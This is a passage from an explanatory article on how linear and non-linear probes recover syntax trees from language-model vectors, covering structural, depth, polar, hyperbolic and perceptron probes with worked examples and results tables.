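To find out which word is the subject, one needs an unbinding vector u that gives 1 when multiplied with the subject's role vector and 0 when multiplied with the object's. Here u = (1, −1) works, since (1, 0) · (1, −1) = 1 and (1, 1) · (1, −1) = 0. Multiplying each row of the sum by u gives

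2 · 1 + 0 · (−1) = 2 and 4 · 1 + 3 · (−1) = 1,

which is (2, 1), the vector for cats. For the object, the unbinding vector is (0, 1), and the result is (0, 3), the vector for dogs. If the two animals swap places, the sum has the rows (2, 2) and (4, 1), and the same subject vector u now gives (0, 3).

The general derivation is just as short. Multiplying the whole sum by the unbinding vector for role j gives

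(f₁ ⊗ r₁ + … + fₙ ⊗ rₙ) uⱼ = f₁(r₁ · uⱼ) + … + fₙ(rₙ · uⱼ) = fⱼ,

because rⱼ · uⱼ is 1 and all the other products are 0. Suitable unbinding vectors exist whenever the role vectors are linearly independent, meaning that none of them is a weighted sum of the others. This requires role vectors with at least as many numbers as there are roles.

Unbinding uses only weighted sums of the stored numbers, with the same weights for every sentence. Comparing the result with each possible filler's vector takes more weighted sums, so the whole procedure is a linear probe, with a separate probe for each role. Relating two things still requires a product, as in the previous section, but the network has already computed it, so the probe doesn't have to.

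There is fairly good evidence that language models store some sentences in roughly this way. McCoy and colleagues fitted sums of filler–role products to the vectors of seven language models. When they replaced the real vectors with the fitted ones, the models' behaviour changed little. They also moved "clever" from the subject to the object in a network's representation of "the clever doctor helped the lawyer", and the network then behaved as if the lawyer were the clever one.

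### Testing the derived probes

In August 2026, Zhang and McCoy directly tested the connection to linear probes in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*. They fitted the formula h = Wx + b to a network's vectors, where x is the sum of products written out as one long list, W is a table of weights, and b is a constant. From the fitted formula, they calculated a probe for each role by undoing W and b, unbinding, and comparing the result with the filler vectors. They then compared these probes with linear probes trained in the usual way.

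One set of networks copied or reversed sequences of six symbols, drawn from a vocabulary of 20. The other set consisted of recent language models and embedding models (models trained to represent a text as one vector). Both kinds read sentences of the form "the linguist will help the chef", with 77 possible nouns and five possible verbs. The table gives some of the accuracies, in per cent. GRUs and LSTMs are recurrent networks with gates that control what they keep in memory.

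| Network | What the probe predicts | Trained probe | Calculated probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| EmbeddingGemma | Subject of the sentence | 99.8 | 100.0 |
| ModernBERT | Subject of the sentence | 99.3 | 89.6 |
| Simple recurrent network, reversing | First symbol | 100.0 | 98.7 |
| GRU, reversing | First symbol | 58.7 | 57.3 |
| LSTM, reversing | First symbol | 65.9 | 75.6 |

Calculated probes mostly performed similarly to trained ones and tended to fail in the same cases. The GRU and the LSTM reversed every test sequence correctly, so their vectors must have contained the first symbol even when the probes failed to recover it. The filler–role formula also fitted well enough that the GRU still reversed 99.96 per cent of sequences when given the fitted vectors instead of its own.

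W probably causes the shortfall. It compresses the list of products from 4,096 numbers to the 256 in the GRU's vector, and in general this can't be undone exactly. The network's own non-linear decoder can still pick out the right symbol from what is left, but a linear probe may not be able to. A sum of products therefore allows linear decoding only if the network also keeps the roles far enough apart. Some of the shortfall may also come from how the probes were trained, since the calculated LSTM probe scored almost 10 points higher than the trained one. A low score for one trained linear probe therefore doesn't prove that every linear probe would do badly.

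Zhang and McCoy also knew all the roles beforehand, because every sequence had six positions and every sentence followed the same template. A search for syntax trees lacks this advantage. The probes in these experiments identified which word was the subject, but not whether the sentence had a relative clause or where a phrase ended. Like edge probes, they were given the structure and predicted the labels. Zhang and McCoy leave syntax trees to future work.

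The formalism extends to trees. *RNNs Implicitly Implement Tensor Product Representations* (2018) compared six sets of roles for sequences of digits, one of which used positions in a tree, such as "left child of right child of root". With roles like these, a researcher could train one linear probe per position, add a label for "empty", and read off the entire tree. But in a binary tree, the number of possible positions doubles with each level, so the first ten levels below the root have 2,046 in total. Exact unbinding would need role vectors with at least that many numbers, about twice as many as the larger version of BERT has in an entire word vector, though approximate unbinding can work with fewer.

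The researcher would also have to guess the right set of roles. The 2018 study's hypothesis was that networks with different architectures use different roles, and that only networks built as trees use tree positions. Another network might number words from the left, or use grammatical roles such as "subject of the relative clause". Linear probes for tree positions could then fail even though the vectors contain the structure.

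## Reading the tree from distances between word vectors

Hewitt and Manning's structural probe predicts the tree distance between every pair of words in a sentence. The full set of tree distances determines the tree, except for the direction and label of each edge, because two words share an edge exactly when the distance between them is 1. A network could therefore encode a syntax tree by placing its word vectors the right distances apart.

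Distances between whole word vectors are unlikely to match distances in the syntax tree, because the vectors also encode meaning, position and much else. Hewitt and Manning therefore hypothesised that a single linear map, the same for every sentence, keeps the syntactic part of the vectors and discards the rest.

### The probe and its training

For words i and j with vectors hᵢ and hⱼ, the predicted distance is

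d(i, j) = ‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖².

B is a table of weights with k rows and one column for each number in a word vector. Multiplying B by the difference between two word vectors gives k numbers, and the double bars with the exponent stand for the sum of their squares. With k = 64 and the larger version of BERT, B has 64 × 1,024 = 65,536 weights. The tagging probe had about 46,000 weights and the bilinear scorer about a million.

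Training adjusts B to make the following sum as small as possible over the sentences of a treebank:

(1/n²) Σ |tree distance(i, j) − d(i, j)|.

The sum runs over all pairs of words in a sentence of length n, and dividing by n² stops long sentences from dominating. Only 19 of the 190 pairs in a 20-word sentence are edges, so training mostly rewards getting the longer distances right.

Papers often call this a linear probe because B is a linear map, but its output is quadratic in the word vectors. Expanding the formula gives the term −2hᵢᵀ(BᵀB)hⱼ, which is a bilinear score. The probe is more restricted than the general bilinear scorer because it gives the same value when the two words are swapped and uses at most k directions in the vector space.

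### Why squared distances suit trees

The sentence "dogs chase small cats" has this dependency tree:

```
chase
├── dogs
└── cats
    └── small
```

If "chase" is at the origin and the edges are perpendicular to each other, each with length 1, then chase = (0, 0, 0), dogs = (1, 0, 0) and cats = (0, 1, 0). "Small" is one edge beyond "cats", so small = (0, 1, 1).

| Pair | Difference | Squared distance | Tree distance |
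|---|---|---|---|
| dogs, chase | (1, 0, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| cats, chase | (0, 1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| small, cats | (0, 0, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| dogs, cats | (1, −1, 0) | 2 | 2 |
| small, chase | (0, 1, 1) | 2 | 2 |
| dogs, small | (1, −1, −1) | 3 | 3 |

*Visualizing and Measuring the Geometry of BERT* (Coenen, Reif and colleagues, 2019) proves that the construction works for any tree. A path of m edges consists of m perpendicular steps of length 1, so by Pythagoras's theorem the squared distance between its ends is m. A sentence of n words needs n − 1 directions, so 64 dimensions are enough to fit the tree of any sentence of up to 65 words exactly.

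The directions don't have to be exactly perpendicular. Coenen and colleagues point out that random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular. If each word were one random step of length 1 from its head, the squared distance between two words four edges apart would typically differ from 4 by about 0.6 in 64 dimensions and 0.15 in 1,024. A network could therefore get roughly the right geometry from local information, by placing each word relative to its head.

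Unsquared distances cannot match tree distances once a word has three dependents. In "dogs often chase cats", "dogs", "often" and "cats" all depend on "chase". "Dogs" and "often" would each have to be at distance 1 from "chase" and at distance 2 from each other, which is possible only if "chase" is halfway between them on a straight line. The same holds for "dogs" and "cats". "Often" and "cats" would then both be opposite "dogs", at the same point, although their tree distance is 2. Squared distances avoid this because the three dependents can lie in perpendicular directions from "chase".

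Hewitt and Manning chose squared distance because it worked better in practice, but they did not explain why. The proof by Coenen and colleagues explains why it is a natural choice, but only experiments can show whether networks actually arrange their vectors this way.

### Turning noisy distances into a tree

A real probe's distances are never exact, so simply linking all pairs at distance 1 would not work. Instead, the decoder finds the minimum spanning tree, which is the tree that connects all the words with the smallest total distance. Kruskal's algorithm does this by going through the pairs from closest to farthest and adding each edge unless its two words are already connected. Here it is for "dogs chase small cats", with invented distances:

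| Pair | Predicted distance | Step |
|---|---|---|
| small, cats | 0.8 | Add the edge |
| cats, chase | 1.1 | Add the edge |
| small, chase | 1.4 | Skip, because "cats" already connects them |
| dogs, chase | 1.5 | Add the edge, which completes the tree |
| dogs, cats | 1.9 | Not needed |
| dogs, small | 2.7 | Not needed |

The result is the correct tree, even though the probe puts "small" closer to "chase" than it puts "dogs". But if the probe had put "small" and "chase" at distance 1.0, the algorithm would have added that edge and skipped the correct one between "cats" and "chase". The UUAS would have fallen from 100 to 67 per cent.

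Some studies use Prim's algorithm, which grows the tree outwards from a single word. It gives the same tree unless some distances are equal. Neither algorithm has trained parameters, and both depend only on the order of the distances. A probe can therefore get every edge right even if its distances are far from the true tree distances, so a high UUAS alone is weak evidence for the exact geometry.

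### Results for ELMo and BERT in 2019

Hewitt and Manning trained and tested the probe on the Penn Treebank. They compared ELMo and BERT with four baselines:

- **Word order** joins each word to the next.
- **ELMo's input vectors** depend on each word's spelling but not on its context or position.
- **The decaying average** gives each word a weighted average of all the input vectors in the sentence, with weights that halve for every word of distance.
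- **The untrained recurrent layer** processes the input vectors with random weights, in a layer of the same size as ELMo's.

| Source of the distances | UUAS (per cent) | DSpr |
|---|---|---|
| Word order | 48.9 | 0.58 |
| ELMo's input vectors | 26.8 | 0.44 |
| Decaying average | 51.7 | 0.61 |
| Untrained recurrent layer | 59.8 | 0.73 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 77.0 | 0.83 |
| Smaller BERT, layer 7 | 79.8 | 0.85 |
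| Larger BERT, layer 15 | 82.5 | 0.86 |
| Larger BERT, layer 16 | 81.7 | 0.87 |

The untrained layer is the most informative baseline. It mixes information from the whole sentence into every word's vector, and the probe gets the same training on it as on ELMo. The trees the probe found in it mostly followed word order, with a few simple deviations. The larger BERT's lead of almost 23 points over this baseline must therefore come largely from what BERT learned in training, not from the probe.

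The probes in the table had a square B, which has over a million weights when the word vectors have 1,024 numbers. Hewitt and Manning then restricted the number of rows in B and found that UUAS stopped improving beyond 64 or 128 rows for all three models. Most of the weights were therefore unnecessary, and the tree distances depend on a small part of the vector space.

The fit is far from exact, however. Every edge should have a squared length of 1, but when Coenen and colleagues applied the probe to layer 16 of the larger BERT, the average ranged from about 1.2 for some grammatical relations to 2.5 for others, such as the link between a passive verb and its auxiliary. The errors differ systematically between relations, so BERT's geometry seems to depart from the treebank's trees in regular ways. Some of the trees also contain mistakes that no ordinary parser would make, such as attaching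 "the" to a verb. This happened in *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes* when Hewitt added more and more nouns between a subject and its verb, although the probe kept the subject and verb close together.

Researchers still use the probe in much the same form. Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, trained it on every layer of 32 open models with up to 8 billion parameters. UUAS typically peaked in the middle layers, and for most models the best layer was in the first half of the network. Two 2026 studies, *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance* and *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies*, still map word vectors to 64 dimensions.

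### Adding direction with a depth probe

In "dogs chase cats" and "cats chase dogs", both nouns are at distance 1 from the verb and at distance 2 from each other. The distances can't tell us which noun is the subject, or even that the verb is the head. Hewitt and Manning recovered the direction of the edges with a second probe for depth, the number of edges between a word and the root:

depth(i) = ‖Chᵢ‖².

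C is another table of weights, trained like B but on depths. In "dogs chase small cats", the squared lengths of the four constructed vectors are already the correct depths: 0 for "chase", 1 for "dogs" and "cats", and 2 for "small". This works only because "chase" is at the origin. Shifting all four vectors by the same amount in the same direction would change their lengths but not the distances between them, so a network could encode distances without encoding depth.

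With vectors from layer 16 of the larger BERT, the word with the smallest predicted depth was the correct root in 90.1 per cent of sentences. The Spearman correlation between true and predicted depths was 0.89. With the untrained recurrent layer, the root was correct in 64.4 per cent of sentences and the correlation was 0.75. Even ELMo's input vectors gave the correct root in 54.3 per cent, probably because the root is usually a verb and a word's form alone often shows that it is a verb.

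Kulmizev and colleagues combined the two probes in 2020 to produce directed trees. *Probing for Labeled Dependency Trees* (Müller-Eberstein, van der Goot and Plank, 2022) calls this combination DirProbe. It makes the shallowest word the root, rules out any head that is deeper than its dependent, and then uses the Chu-Liu-Edmonds algorithm to find the tree with the smallest total distance among the remaining edges.

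### Separating rotation from scaling

Limisiewicz and Mareček (2020), in *Introducing Orthogonal Constraint in Structural Probes*, rewrote the distance formula to show which directions in the vector space the probe uses. Any table B can be split into three steps, B = UDVᵀ, where Vᵀ rotates the vectors (possibly with a reflection), D stretches or shrinks each coordinate, and U rotates the result. The last rotation changes no distances, so it drops out, leaving

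d(i, j) = ‖s ⊙ Vᵀ(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖².

Here s is a list of scaling factors, one for each coordinate, and ⊙ multiplies two lists element by element. This orthogonal probe can represent exactly the same distances as the original probe with a square B. But several orthogonal probes can share one rotation while each has its own scaling factors, and a probe ignores any coordinate whose factor is zero.

On the larger BERT and an English treebank from Universal Dependencies, the orthogonal probe reached a correlation of 0.842 for distance, compared with 0.843 for the original probe. For depth, the orthogonal probe reached 0.858 and the original 0.856. Most of the scaling factors went to zero during training, so the distance probe needed only 189 of the 1,024 coordinates and the depth probe 137, with practically no loss in performance.

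Limisiewicz and Mareček then added a penalty that pushed more factors to zero. The correlation for depth was still 0.822 using a single coordinate, while the correlation for distance fell to 0.746 using 14 coordinates. This difference makes sense geometrically, because depth is one number per word, while exact tree distances need a separate direction for every edge.

After joint training, the distance probe used 126 coordinates and the depth probe used 62, with 48 in common. Neither shared any with the probes for a hierarchy of word meanings, in which "dog", for example, comes under "animal". BERT's vectors therefore seem to encode syntax fairly separately from this aspect of word meaning.

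### Labelling the relations

Müller-Eberstein and colleagues extended the structural probe to full dependency trees with a probe called DepProbe. Every word has only one head, so the label on an edge can be treated as a property of the dependent. DepProbe therefore predicts labels the way a tagging probe does:

probabilities of the labels for word i = softmax(Lhᵢ).

L has one row for each of 37 labels, including "root". DepProbe starts the tree with the word most likely to be the root. It then repeatedly finds the unattached word closest to any word in the tree and attaches it to that word. All edges point away from the root, so no depth probe is necessary. But choosing the wrong root reverses every edge on the path between it and the correct root.

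Müller-Eberstein and colleagues trained and tested DepProbe, DirProbe and a full parser on 13 languages. Both probes used frozen vectors from multilingual BERT. The table gives average scores. LAS, the labelled attachment score, is the percentage of words with both the correct head and label.

| Method | Trained weights | UAS | LAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| DirProbe | 197,000 | 70 | – |
| DepProbe | 127,000 | 67 | 60 |
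| Full parser | 183 million | 91 | 88 |

A LAS of 60 from two linear maps is good evidence that the frozen vectors contain much of the labelled tree. The gap to the parser is harder to interpret, because training the parser also changed BERT's weights. The depth probe is a likelier cause of DirProbe's lead over DepProbe than the more complex search to which Müller-Eberstein and colleagues attribute it. If every head must be shallower than its dependent, no cycle can form, and the search amounts to choosing the closest permitted head for each word.

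### Reading the relation from an angle

The structural probe uses only the length of the mapped difference B(hᵢ − hⱼ), but this difference also has a direction. Chi and colleagues had found in 2020 that, in multilingual BERT, the differences between heads and their dependents cluster by grammatical relation. Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2024), in *A polar coordinate system represents syntax in large language models*, built a probe on this idea. Their polar probe predicts distance with the usual formula and chooses the relation by

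relation(i, j) = the c with the largest |cos(B(hᵢ − hⱼ), V_c)|.

V_c is the average mapped difference between head and dependent for relation c in the training data. The cosine is 1 for vectors in the same direction, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. The cosine's size determines the relation, and its sign shows which word is the head.

In the constructed vectors for "dogs chase small cats", the step from verb to subject is (1, 0, 0) and the step from verb to object is (0, 1, 0). If these directions were the same in every sentence, "cats chase dogs" would have "cats" at (1, 0, 0) and "dogs" at (0, 1, 0). The distances would match those in "dogs chase cats", but the direction from the verb to each noun would show which one is the subject.

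To train B, Diego-Simón and colleagues added a second term to the structural probe's loss and gave it a weight of 10. For every two edges in a batch, this term is

(cosine between the two mapped edges − target)²,

with a target of 1 if the relations are the same and 0 if they differ.

Making squared distances match tree distances conflicts with giving each relation a single direction when a relation occurs twice in a sentence. In "the dogs chase the cats", put "chase" at the origin and let s, o and t be perpendicular unit vectors for the subject, object and determiner relations. The first "the" is at s + t and the second is at o + t. They differ by s − o, so their squared distance is 2, but they are four edges apart in the tree. The structural probe's construction avoids this by giving the two determiner edges different directions, whereas the polar probe is trained to give them the same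 direction.

The minimum spanning tree for this sentence is still correct, because every edge has length 1 and all other pairs of words are farther apart. This may help explain why the polar probe matched the structural probe's UUAS.

The polar probe was much better at telling relations apart. Diego-Simón and colleagues measured how often two edges with the same relation had a higher cosine than two edges with different relations, where chance is 50 per cent. The polar probe scored 95 per cent, the structural probe 74 and the raw activations 80. The raw activations probably do well because nouns, verbs and other parts of speech form clusters, so the difference between a noun and a verb partly indicates their relation. On an untrained language model, the polar probe scored 50 per cent.

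For complete trees, the LAS at layer 16 was 70.2 for the larger BERT, 62.9 for Llama-2-7B and 60.6 for Mistral-7B. The last two are much larger models from 2023, but they compute each word's vector without using later words, so the vector for "chef" in "The chef who ran to the store was out of food" cannot depend on "was". This probably explains at least part of BERT's lead. The best results for Llama-2 came from a map to 128 dimensions, close to the range in which the original probe stopped improving. A follow-up, *Polar probe linearly decodes semantic structures from LLMs* (2026), extends the method from syntax to meaning.

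### Trees in reasoning tasks

Structural probes can also be used to detect trees that are not syntactic. Dawes, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *H-Probes*, gave language models a drawing of a small binary tree with randomly numbered nodes and asked for the shortest path between two or three of them. The prompt includes the correct tree, so the result doesn't depend on a linguist's choice of grammar.

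The main experiment had 1,000 such problems, on trees with three or seven nodes. The models were three reasoning models with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters, distilled from DeepSeek-R1, and three older chat models of similar sizes. Dawes and colleagues recorded the activations for the node numbers in each model's final answer. They kept only the ten directions in which these activations varied most, and within them trained two probes on half of the examples:

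distance(i, j) = ‖B(xᵢ − xⱼ)‖ and depth(i) = w · xᵢ + b.

Here x is the reduced vector of ten numbers, B maps it to between two and five dimensions, w is a list of weights and b is a constant. With five dimensions, B has 50 weights, so it can memorise little.

| Reasoning model | Correct paths (per cent) | Mean squared error of distance | Correlation for depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 22.7 | 1.23 | 0.39 |
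| 7 billion parameters | 70.5 | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| 14 billion parameters | 88.5 | 0.40 | 0.37 |

For the largest model, the typical error in distance was about 0.6 edges, out of a maximum possible distance of 4. Distances were more accurate on problems the model solved correctly. Correlations for depth were modest, at about 0.4, although Dawes and colleagues say the probes reconstructed depth well too. The distance probe also transferred fairly well to deeper trees, with up to 31 nodes, but the depth correlation on those trees was only 0.2 to 0.3.

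These probes use unsquared distances, which limits how well they can fit. A path between two nodes is a chain, so its nodes can lie on a straight line at the right distances. But a route through three chosen nodes can include a node and all three of its neighbours, and unsquared distances can't match that exactly, as "dogs often chase cats" showed. Some of the error may therefore come from the formula rather than the models.

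Dawes and colleagues also tested whether the models use the six directions found by the distance and depth probes. They took problems that a model had solved, removed these directions from its activations, and had it answer again. In the 14-billion-parameter reasoning model, accuracy fell much further than when they removed six random directions, and about as far as when they removed the six directions in which the activations varied most during the model's written reasoning.

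This shows that the model depends on information in those six directions, but that information may not be the tree. The probes were restricted to the ten directions in which the node activations varied most, so any directions they found would carry a lot of information, whereas six random directions from the whole activation space carry very little. A better control would have been six random directions from among the same ten.

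The results were weaker on more natural tasks. For GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, another language model judged which steps of a solution depended on which earlier steps. The correlation for distance between steps was 0.29 in the 14-billion-parameter reasoning model and 0.26 in the chat model. Removing the distance directions lowered accuracy on previously solved problems by 5.5 points in the reasoning model and 33.8 points in the chat model, while removing random directions lowered it by 2.7 and 6.2 points.

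On questions about common ancestors from the HiBench benchmark, the reasoning model kept 52 per cent of its correct answers after the removal, compared with 73 per cent after the removal of random directions. But it also correctly answered some questions it had previously got wrong, so its overall accuracy did not change.

Ten directions were not enough to capture all of the tree structure. When Dawes and colleagues kept 50, the probe's correlations rose substantially, but removing the directions it found had a much smaller effect on the model's output. They conclude that the structure is not confined to a subspace with only a few dimensions, and that their probes isolate only an easily interpreted part of it. This is compatible with the results for syntax, where the original probe kept improving up to 64 or 128 dimensions and the orthogonal probe lost accuracy when restricted to 14.

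### What the experimenter supplies

Structural probes largely meet Chrupała and Alishahi's objection to complex decoders, because the only trained part is a single linear map. However, the experimenter decides in advance that the tree should appear as squared distances, and trains the map on correct trees. *A Tale of a Probe and a Parser* (2020) trains a similar probe with a built-in requirement that the output be a tree. It reports a reviewer's objection that one could no longer tell whether the probe had discovered the trees by itself, and replies that the same criticism applies to the structural probe, since its training distances come from the same trees.

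That reply seems right, but training the probe on trees does not invalidate the result. The baselines received the same training and did much worse, so supervision alone cannot explain BERT's scores. Because of the supervision, however, we cannot claim that the network's vectors single out this tree among all the structures one might look for, since a probe trained on a different grammar might also find a good map.

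The fixed geometry makes a high score more informative, because a network could easily have failed the test. Hewitt and Manning acknowledge that a bilinear scorer or a deep network would probably recover more edges, and describe their own hypothesis, that every pair of words is the right distance apart, as extremely strict. A high score supports that hypothesis only approximately, because edge lengths in BERT are uneven and the probe tends to link neighbouring words, as Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2025) documented in *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models*.

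A low score rules out only this geometry, since the network may store the tree in a form that no linear map turns into distances. *A Non-Linear Structural Probe* (2021) allows for some of these other forms by using a non-linear map, but this makes the decoder more powerful.

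## Using non-linear probes, parsers and language models as decoders

A stronger decoder can find trees that the structural probe misses, but it can also build trees that the network never computed. Decoders range from probes with about as many trained weights as the structural probe to language models with billions.

### Changing the distance with a kernel

*A Non-Linear Structural Probe* keeps the structural probe's table B and changes only the distance formula. It uses a kernel κ, which is a function that scores how similar two vectors are. Any kernel of a suitable kind also defines a squared distance:

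d(i, j) = κ(i, i) − 2κ(i, j) + κ(j, j).

If κ(i, j) is the product (Bhᵢ) · (Bhⱼ), this is the structural probe's own formula. The most successful alternative was the radial basis function (RBF) kernel, exp(−‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖² / 2σ²), where σ is a constant. It equals 1 for identical vectors and approaches 0 as they move apart, which gives

d(i, j) = 2 − 2 exp(−‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖² / 2σ²).

The table shows the results for the last layer of multilingual BERT. All these probes have the same number of trained weights.

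| Language | UUAS, linear | UUAS, polynomial | UUAS, RBF | DSpr, linear | DSpr, RBF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basque | 58.4 | 50.1 | 61.0 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| English | 58.0 | 59.7 | 62.8 | 0.74 | 0.72 |
| Finnish | 59.9 | 57.1 | 63.1 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Korean | 68.6 | 67.6 | 71.9 | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| Tamil | 48.5 | 54.4 | 57.0 | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| Turkish | 58.9 | 55.3 | 61.7 | 0.68 | 0.68 |

The RBF probe found significantly more edges in all six languages. The paper concludes from this that BERT encodes at least part of its syntactic knowledge non-linearly, but I don't think that follows.

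The RBF distance rises whenever the linear distance rises, so for any table B the two formulas rank all pairs of words in the same order. The minimum spanning tree depends only on this order. A linear probe with the RBF probe's B would output the same trees, so the gain must come from training finding a better B.

The RBF formula probably helps because its distance cannot exceed 2. The probe can't match a tree distance of 5, however far apart it pushes two words, so the training signal for distant pairs fades. As a result, training concentrates on close pairs, including those joined by an edge in the tree. *A Non-Linear Structural Probe* gives a similar reason for the fall in DSpr in three of the six languages.

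The paper also points out that the RBF kernel resembles attention, the mechanism BERT uses to update each word's vector with information from other words. Both involve the exponential of a product of mapped vectors. But the resemblance holds only if all mapped vectors have the same length, and the exponential alone does not change any of the trees.

The polynomial kernel, ((Bhᵢ) · (Bhⱼ) + c) raised to a fixed power, can reorder the pairs, so it allows new trees. It raised UUAS in English and Tamil and lowered it in the other four languages. These results are weak evidence that BERT stores syntax non-linearly.

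### Hyperbolic space

In *Probing BERT in Hyperbolic Spaces*, Chen, Fu and colleagues (2021) replaced the flat space of the structural probe with hyperbolic space, which is curved, because the number of nodes in a tree can grow exponentially with depth. The volume of a ball also grows exponentially with its radius in hyperbolic space, but only as a power of the radius in flat space, so hyperbolic space has more room for the lower levels of the tree.

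Their probe uses the Poincaré ball, a model of hyperbolic space that consists of all points less than 1 unit from the centre. Hyperbolic distances grow faster towards the edge. A point at radius r has a hyperbolic distance of ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)) from the centre, which is 1.1 at radius 0.5, 2.9 at 0.9 and 5.3 at 0.99.

Distances in hyperbolic space also behave more like distances in a tree. For two points at radius 0.9, in perpendicular directions from the centre, the shortest route between them is 88 per cent as long as the route through the centre, compared with 71 per cent in flat space. In a tree, the figure is 100 per cent for two dependents of the same word, because the only route between them goes through that word. The hyperbolic figure gets closer to 100 per cent as the points move outwards.

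The Poincaré probe maps word vectors linearly to 64 dimensions, maps the results into the Poincaré ball, and then applies a second, 64 × 64 linear map, which is redundant in theory but makes training more stable. For BERT-large, the two linear maps have about 70,000 weights in total. Training adjusts these weights so that the squared hyperbolic distance between two words approximates their distance in the syntax tree.

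| Vectors | UUAS, linear probe | UUAS, Poincaré probe | DSpr, linear probe | DSpr, Poincaré probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELMo's input vectors | 26.8 | 25.8 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Word positions only | 48.9 | 45.7 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 77.0 | 79.8 | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| Smaller BERT, layer 7 | 79.8 | 83.7 | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| Larger BERT, layer 16 | 81.7 | 85.9 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

The Poincaré probe raised scores only for vectors that contain context, so it isn't simply better at building trees from any vectors. The gains were largest for long sentences. Chen and colleagues did not test the probe on the untrained recurrent layer, where the linear probe had scored 59.8. That layer would have been a harder test because its vectors also mix information from the whole sentence.

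Unlike the RBF distance, the hyperbolic distance depends on where two vectors lie as well as on how far apart they are, so the probe can output trees that a linear probe with the same map cannot. The argument from volume explains this gain less well than it seems to, because it concerns ordinary distances and the probe uses squared ones. Squared distances in 64 flat dimensions can already fit any tree of up to 65 words. The hard part is finding one map that works for every sentence, and a curved space may simply suit BERT's imperfect arrangement of vectors better. Chen and colleagues don't conclude that BERT's syntax is hyperbolic.

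The curvature also makes the result harder to interpret. In flat space, the difference between two vectors means the same thing everywhere, so the polar probe can read a grammatical relation from the direction of that difference. In the Poincaré ball, the same difference covers a longer distance near the edge than near the centre.

### Same probe, different training

If training alone can explain the RBF probe's gain, a linear probe should also improve with a better training objective. *A Tale of a Probe and a Parser* had already tested this in 2020. It compares the structural probe with a simple parser that has the same matrix B, distance formula and minimum spanning tree search, but a different training objective. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell later called this parser the perceptron probe.

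The structural probe's loss adds up the errors in all the distances. The perceptron probe's loss is

(total predicted distance along the correct tree) − (total predicted distance along the minimum spanning tree).

Here are both losses for "dogs chase small cats", with invented distances and before any division by sentence length.

| Pair | Tree distance | Prediction 1 | Prediction 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
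| small, cats | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| cats, chase | 1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| dogs, chase | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| small, chase | 2 | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| dogs, cats | 2 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| dogs, small | 3 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| **Structural loss** | | 1.8 | 2.2 |
| **Perceptron loss** | | 0 | 0.1 |

With the first prediction, the minimum spanning tree is already correct, so the perceptron loss is zero and training on it leaves the distances unchanged. Training on the structural loss still adjusts all six distances. With the second prediction, the minimum spanning tree wrongly links "small" to "chase", because this tree has a total distance of 3.3 and the correct tree has 3.4. Perceptron training then moves "cats" and "chase" closer together and "small" and "chase" further apart.

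The perceptron probe only has to learn which words are near each other and which are far apart. If it predicted a distance of 1 for every edge and 2 for every other pair of words, its UUAS would be 100 per cent. But for "dogs", the predicted distances would be 1, 2 and 2 instead of 1, 2 and 3, and the Spearman correlation would be only 0.87.

The experiment used the last layer of multilingual BERT and treebanks in nine languages. The perceptron probe had the higher UUAS in seven languages, leading by 11.1 points in English, but the structural probe had the higher DSpr in all nine. Recalculating DSpr from distances along each probe's output trees, instead of its raw predictions, reduced the average difference to 0.0006 in the perceptron probe's favour. The perceptron probe's poor original DSpr therefore came mostly from its raw distances, not from worse trees.

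A researcher could therefore reach opposite conclusions about which method finds more syntax in the same vectors, depending on the metric. The paper tentatively recommends UUAS, which is the right choice for testing whether a linear map makes the edges recoverable, but testing whether BERT's geometry reflects tree distances requires DSpr and a loss that trains for it. Either way, the researcher should choose the metric before seeing the scores.

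The 11.1 points are more than twice the 4.8 points that the RBF kernel gained in English on similar data. A low UUAS from a linear structural probe may therefore be a reason to change the loss before trying a more powerful decoder.

### A full parser on frozen activations

The perceptron probe is a parser only in how it is trained, whereas a full neural parser also learns how to combine information from different words. A common design is the biaffine attention parser (Dozat and Manning, 2017), which *Sort by Structure* (2022) trains alongside a light tree probe. The table lists the parts of a typical version that takes frozen vectors of 1,024 numbers, with three recurrent layers of 400 units in each direction and 37 grammatical relations.

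| Part | What it does | Trained weights |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent layers | Read the sentence in both directions and compute a new vector for every word | 12.2 million |
| Four small networks | Turn each new vector into separate vectors for the word as a head and as a dependent | 1.0 million |
| Edge scorer | Scores every possible head with a bilinear formula and an added term for the head alone | 0.25 million |
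| Label scorer | Scores the 37 relations for each edge | 0.38 million |
| Tree search | Finds the highest-scoring tree | None |

The total of 13.8 million is about 210 times the 65,536 weights of a structural probe with 64 dimensions. Nearly all of the 13.8 million are in the recurrent layers, the part that can learn to parse.

Chen and colleagues measured how much difference such a layer makes by inserting a single GRU between the frozen vectors and the structural probe's distance formula, and training it together with the probe. Their probes learned distance and depth at the same time, so the scores without the GRU are lower than those reported above.

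| Vectors | UUAS without the GRU | UUAS with the GRU |
|---|---|---|
| ELMo's input vectors | 20.1 | 68.4 |
| Word positions only | 43.4 | 46.7 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 69.8 | 87.8 |
| Smaller BERT, layer 7 | 73.8 | 79.3 |

Since ELMo's input vectors lack context, the GRU must have computed most of the structure itself. It could do so because the vectors identify the words. Vectors that record only word positions lack this information, and their score barely changed.

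The GRU, the stronger decoder, also reduced BERT's lead over the input vectors from 54 points to 11 and put ELMo ahead of BERT. The choice of decoder therefore changed which network appeared to encode more syntax.

A full parser's high score shows that the activations are useful for building a parser. To learn about the network, a researcher has to train the same parser on the network's input vectors and compare the two scores. Even then, the difference shows only what the parser could not learn from its own training data.

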